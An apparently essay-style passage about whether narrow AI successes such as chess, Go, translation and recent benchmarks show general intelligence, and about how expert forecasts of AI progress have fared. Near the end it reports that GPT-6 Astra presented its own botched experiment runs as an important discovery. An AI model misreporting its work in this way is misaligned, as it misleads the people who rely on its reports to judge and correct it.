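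In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Proofs of intractability that assumed the hypothesis therefore no longer support their conclusions. Van Rooij and colleagues' reduction assumes only that NP-hard problems cannot be solved quickly, a weaker conjecture that is still open.

### Must a machine model the brain?

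Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith give a different mathematical argument, based on the complexity of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), reason as follows:

1. General AI must be at least comparable to people in intelligence.
2. The only way to build it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
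3. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how they behave.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore, general AI is impossible.

They compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine and think engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence. In their view, overcoming the obstacle would take a bigger mathematical advance than the invention of calculus.

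Many complex systems are indeed hard to predict. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow so quickly that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day two months from now. But a computer can simulate realistic weather, with storms that form and move as real ones do. Similarly, general AI has to behave intelligently, but it does not need to predict what any particular brain will do. People cannot predict exactly what a colleague will say in a meeting, but they can often take over the colleague's job.

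The second premise is the least plausible. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other ways of building general AI, but Anthropic built Claude without modelling a brain, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Conversation is an even more direct test. Landgrebe and Smith devote part of their book to explaining why "conversation machines are doomed to fail". In an endorsement of the book, the philosopher Ernie Lepore says they fail because every dialogue is different, so patterns from old dialogues never work in new ones. However, language models learned patterns general enough to work in new conversations. They still make mistakes that people would not, but the difficulty of predicting a brain is no reason to think they always will.

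## What success at narrow tasks shows about general ability

A machine could hold conversations and prove theorems and still be unable to do most of what people do, so it is unclear how much either success shows about general ability. People have often misjudged such successes. Chess is the best-documented case because several experts wrote down in advance what they thought a machine's victory would mean.

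### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three pioneers of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They thought so because no machine could examine every line of play, so they expected a strong program to pick out promising moves much as people do. Their own program worked through a list of goals, such as keeping the king safe, and considered only moves that served one of them. Newell and Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

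It took nearly 40 years, and the winning program did not play as people do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. As Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2026), it had the same basic design as the chess programs of the early 1950s, with one part that looked ahead and another that scored each position. Suppose one move allows replies that leave the program with scores of +3 or −5, and another allows replies that leave it with +1 or 0. The program values each move by the reply that is worst for it, so the first move is worth −5 and the second is worth 0, and it plays the second. IBM's engineers built the scoring part around some 8,000 features of chess positions, which were useless for anything except chess.

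In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. After Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996, he told the New York Times that he "used to think chess required thought" and now realised it didn't. He concluded only that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, not that Deep Blue was intelligent or that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

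In 1996 he had treated the chess victory as an isolated case, but by 2023 he saw it as part of a series of advances. He told an interviewer that year that machines' victories at chess and Go, followed by progress in translation and in answering difficult questions, had undermined some of his core beliefs about how far machines were from human intelligence.

### Go and translation

After 1997 many researchers moved on to Go, where looking ahead at every possible move works badly. Plaat describes an important advance from 2006, a method that judges a move by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. It concentrates on the moves that do well and ignores many others, an approach earlier programmers had considered reckless. Programs improved but then stayed at strong amateur level for years. Experts still thought grandmaster level was at least a decade away when AlphaGo,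 which added neural networks to this method, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

Translation seemed to need general intelligence for a different reason. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which a boy finds his toy box. To translate "pen" correctly, a translator has to know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel concluded that a machine could not translate as well as a person without something like an encyclopedia of general knowledge, and he thought the idea of giving it one was absurd.

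### "AI-complete" tasks

Researchers later called such tasks AI-complete. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, where a fast solution to any one would provide a fast solution to all the others. A machine that could do an AI-complete task as well as people would supposedly be a general AI, and could therefore do everything else.

| Task | Why it seemed to need general AI | What happened |
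|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | People use their knowledge of the world to interpret a scene | Narrow networks matched people on a standard test by 2015 |
| Reading distorted text | Websites relied on it to tell people from programs | Google reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest kind in 2014 |
| Translation | The right meaning of a word can depend on any fact | Narrow networks became good enough for everyday use, and language models then improved on them |
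| Driving | Almost anything can happen on a road | Narrow systems carry passengers in some cities |
| Open-ended conversation | Any subject may come up | Broad language models do it routinely |
| Handling the unexpected in any real-world job | It covers nearly everything people do | Unsolved |

The term "AI-complete" rested on a misleading analogy with NP-complete problems. Computer scientists show that a problem is NP-complete by giving an exact procedure for converting other problems into it. Nobody had such a procedure for converting other tasks, such as plumbing repairs, into translation. The term also blurred the difference between translating every possible sentence correctly and matching human translators on most ordinary documents. The first may well require general knowledge, but human translators don't manage it either, and a system can do the second with much less knowledge.

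The label was most accurate for conversation. The machines that mastered conversation can also write programs, explain contracts and solve mathematical problems. So some tasks seem to need broad ability, but experts were poor at identifying which ones.

### Rival interpretations of a narrow success

Hofstadter concluded in 1996 that each success reveals one more task that does not need general intelligence. Others have treated each success as progress towards general AI. Mitchell notes that admirers called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and GPT-3 was described as a step towards general intelligence.

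Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Bar-Hillel, used "first-step fallacy" for the belief that any success at a narrow task, however trivial, is a step along a continuous path to general AI. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey can get closer to the moon by climbing higher trees, but it can't reach the moon that way. The first of Mitchell's four fallacies is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum.

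Many researchers who work on general AI share her doubt about the continuum. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, uses the name "core AGI hypothesis" for the idea that building systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise differs in kind from building narrow ones (*Generative AI vs. AGI*, 2023). He applied this idea to the language models of 2023. He thought they were still narrow, but that people failed to notice because the internet covers a much wider range of tasks than any one person's experience. He argued that improving such models step by step was not a practical way to reach human-level AI.

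Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. He also found reason for optimism in Moravec's paradox, since if chess and Go turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might too. One reader objected that board games have a fixed set of pieces and moves, whereas mathematics is open-ended, but the results of 2026 support Ngo about mathematics.

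Dreyfus's monkey analogy shows that progress on a narrow task can be a dead end, but not that it always is. Early aeroplanes could not reach the moon either, but engineers used some of what they learned from them about structures and control to build spacecraft. Dreyfus's criticism is fair when someone infers progress toward general AI from a success without asking how the machine achieved it.

### The AI effect

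The AI effect is people's tendency to stop thinking a task requires intelligence once a machine does it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the best-known summary, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation once they understand how it works.

Some of the tendency to discount machines' abilities is bias. The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested that people may want to keep a special role for themselves, and they have done the same with other animals. Anthropologists used to define humans as the animal that makes tools, for example, but looked for a new definition after Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees make them in 1960. It is also a mistake to dismiss an ability because we understand how it works. Neuroscientists may one day understand how people reason, and that will not make people less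 intelligent.

Lowering one's opinion of a task after a machine masters it can be a reasonable correction. People valued chess as a sign of general intelligence because every good player they had met was also intelligent in other ways. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess well without being intelligent in those other ways. Similarly, a doctor who finds that a symptom is common in healthy people should stop relying on it for diagnosis.

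The correction becomes unfair when someone makes it after every success and never counts any success as evidence. People can guard against this by naming in advance a task, or a combination of tasks, that would change their minds.

### How much should one success change our beliefs?

A calculation can separate two conclusions that people often run together: that a task does not need general ability, and that general AI is near. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a certain task needs general ability. If it does not, they think there is a 64% chance that a machine will master it within ten years. If it does, they put the chance at only 4%, because the machine would have to be general AI. When a machine masters the task, the probability that the task needs general ability falls to

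(0.5 × 0.04) ÷ (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.02 ÷ 0.34, or about 6%.

If a machine succeeds at one task but proves useless at everything else, as Deep Blue did, the probability that it has general ability drops to zero. Hofstadter was therefore right to change his mind about chess.

Now suppose the same person starts out 10% confident that general AI is near, meaning less than 20 years away. How much a success should raise this figure depends on the method:

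| What happens within ten years | Chance if general AI is near | Chance if it is not | Resulting belief that it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine succeeds with a method that works only on this task | 25% | 20% | 12% |
| A machine succeeds with a method that also works on many others | 45% | 10% | 33% |
| No machine succeeds | 30% | 70% | 5% |

The middle row, for example, comes from (0.1 × 0.45) ÷ (0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.10), or one in three. A success with a specialised method barely changes the probability that general AI is close, because engineers would often find such methods whether or not it was. A success with a transferable method more than triples that probability.

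The numbers are invented, but two points hold whatever the numbers are. How much a success counts depends on how much more likely it would be if general AI were near than if it were far off. Also, the average of the three final beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the starting belief, which here is 10%. So anyone who would treat ten more years of failure as evidence that general AI is far off must treat success as at least some evidence that it is near. Someone who says "it is only computation" after every success and "machines still can't do it" after every failure breaks this rule.

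### Which methods have transferred

The method behind Deep Blue, which combined looking ahead with scoring positions, transferred very little to other tasks. Plaat had used it for draughts and Othello as well as chess, but it failed even at Go. IBM's Watson also transferred poorly. It beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then spent years trying to apply it to medicine before selling much of its health-data business in 2022.

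AlphaGo shows that it can take years to judge whether a method transfers. A successor, AlphaZero, used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in 2017, with no human games to study. All three games have exact rules and a clear winner, but one technique from both systems, rewarding a network for success so that it improves by trial and error, later became important outside games. Developers now use versions of it to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. An observer in 2016 could not easily have known which parts of AlphaGo would prove useful elsewhere.

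Training on text has transferred far more widely than any of these. Language models start without a dictionary or grammar and develop their own representation of what words mean while learning to predict text. Fortune (2026) quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 observation that systems worked much better when people put no linguistic knowledge into them. A method that needs no hand-written knowledge of language can work on anything people write about, including law and programming.

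One model can now do many kinds of office work. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, analysing scientific data, building websites and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Language models also lead a ranking of robot-control programs, although robots still fail at many ordinary chores. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best language models went in six months from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. A win by one of these models is better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's win at chess was, because the same model can do many other tasks.

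Goertzel could reply that all these tasks still resemble something on the internet. He pointed out that people keep inventing tasks that nobody could do a century ago, and he expected language models to remain tied to what people knew when developers collected the training text. The new mathematical proofs weaken this argument, because nobody had written them down before. But proving theorems is a familiar kind of task, and the proofs do not show that a model could establish a new science.

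### Do scores on different tests rise together?

If language models have something like general ability, a model that does well on one test should usually do well on others. Psychologists find this pattern in people, and in 2023 David Ilić reported it in language models. He analysed the scores of 1,232 models on a popular set of tests and found that one underlying factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. The same year, Ryan Burnell and others compared 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic skill at modelling language.

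These correlations do not show that improving at one task makes a model better at another. Larger models are usually trained on more data of every kind, so they could do better at law and at chemistry for separate reasons. The tests were also all written, so the common factor may not extend to physical or social skills. The pattern still matters to engineers because it means that one expensive change, such as training a larger model, can improve many abilities at once, which was never true of chess programs.

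The best models still have different strengths and weaknesses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses an index that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, four points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored only 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. If the scales are comparable, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores was wider than its overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

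The names of tests can also make a success look more general than it is. Mitchell notes that machines surpassed people on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and journalists then wrote headlines saying that AI was better than humans at answering questions. The test covered only a narrow version of that skill, and models could sometimes use statistical clues to get the right answers.

### Asking experts how far their fields have come

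Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research before he became an economist, proposed estimating the distance to general AI from steady progress on narrow problems. In 2012 he asked experts how far their own field had come in 20 years, as a share of the distance to human ability. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed 5–10% for the area he knew best, and several colleagues agreed. At 5% every 20 years, a field would take 400 years to cover the whole distance and would have 380 left. Hanson concluded that general AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

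He took one sensible precaution, which was to ask about each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier. Otherwise they might have redefined it around whatever had gone well. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers he collected up to 2017, and extending them at a constant rate gives dates that one can now compare with events:

| Field and expert | Progress in 20 years | Implied date of human-level ability | Position in late 2026 |
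|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 2392 | GPT-3 matched students on most of one set of problems in 2023, but critics found weaknesses |
| Natural language processing (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 2093 | Models converse, summarise and translate routinely |
| Language (Henry Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 2196 | The same |
| Robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | After 3990 | Figure's robots succeeded in 56% of attempts at household chores in unfamiliar homes |

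These dates were far too late for language, even if models still fall short of the best human writers. Such abilities seemed remote at the time. In his post, Hanson wrote that the most impressive demonstration he saw at a 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% relevant to the main event.

One reason for the failure is that progress was not steady, as a larger survey in 2016 had already suggested. Two-thirds of its respondents thought progress was accelerating. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies the same calculation to the answers from Hanson's experts and from the 2016 survey. The answers from Hanson's experts imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while the 107 usable answers from 2016 imply 36 years. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had spent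 at least 20 years in their field, as Hanson's experts had, and their answers imply 142 years. Answers from people with less than ten years' experience imply 24 years.

More fundamentally, Hanson's calculation wrongly assumed that each field would have to reach human level using its own methods. In 2012, researchers in translation, question answering and summarising had separate methods, and their estimates may have been quite accurate for those methods. Then one method that worked across fields, training large networks on text, replaced most of them. Nobody could have predicted this from a survey of progress in each field.

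Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that experts expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years when asked for a date, yet reported that most fields had covered only 5% or 10% of the distance in the previous 20 years. Forecasts were still inconsistent in October 2023, when 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations only by 2116.

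Hanson's method forecasts from current abilities, which Erdil warned against. Erdil thinks such forecasting works fairly well for tasks that machines already do to some minimal standard, but badly for tasks they cannot do at all. He illustrates this with a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what machines could and couldn't do. The table did not mention answering questions, programming, mathematics or creating images.

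Erdil prefers to start from what he thought developers still lacked in March 2025, a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumed that finding one would take more computation than AI developers had already used, which was at most about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, but no more than 10<sup>45</sup>, his upper limit for evolution's search. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to be enough, and the total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15 factors, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong, then argued that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for an inferior method with more computation. He has little evidence that each factor of ten is equally likely, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

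### How recent forecasts have fared

Early forecasts were far too optimistic. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and a year later Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15. More recent experts have done better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' forecasts of particular AI milestones with what happened, and finds that six came later than expected and six came earlier.

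Since 2025, most forecasting errors have instead been underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

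| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
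| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given only a 7% chance of a result like the last one by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, so he had expected success at one task to transfer less than it did.

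He also explains a mistake about scale that applies to Hanson's method. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will conclude that a field has barely moved when it goes from 2% to 4%, even though its score has doubled and may be only a few more doublings from the top.

Most of these forecasts were about tests whose answers a computer or an expert can check, and AI has improved fastest on such tests. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. So the forecasts about the economy as a whole were more accurate than those about tests, which were the most mistaken.

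### Performance on real work

Epoch AI tried to measure this gap by giving models its own employees' work and grading the results as it would grade a person's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index of test scores and are almost level on it, but Fable met 82% of the requirements on average and Astra met 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

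*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two such failures from an earlier round. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. In the other, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one. Models generally did better at well-defined work such as programming and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement.

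A person still has to find and correct a model's mistakes, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work is ready to automate. A model must also meet all of a task's requirements to complete it. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 95%, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. A fairly small improvement in the average score could therefore produce a sudden increase in the number of tasks that models complete.

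No model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. In the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. This is a practical example of the AI effect. Like critics' lists of missing features, a test that drops tasks once machines master them selects for what machines cannot yet do.

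OpenAI's figures on its own research are more favourable. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for running finished models.

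According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers delegated. People presumably delegate tasks they expect agents to manage, so the success rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress since March.

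Neither company's work is typical, since both employ people who understand AI models and do most of their work on computers. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, considered a wider range of computer work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick judged that the model "almost" met this definition but still fell well short of people in important parts of many tasks. He found its shortcomings harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

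The work that OpenAI still reserves for people is also hard to define. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system. Nobody has a test for those decisions as clear as winning a game of chess, so it will be harder to tell when machines can make them well.
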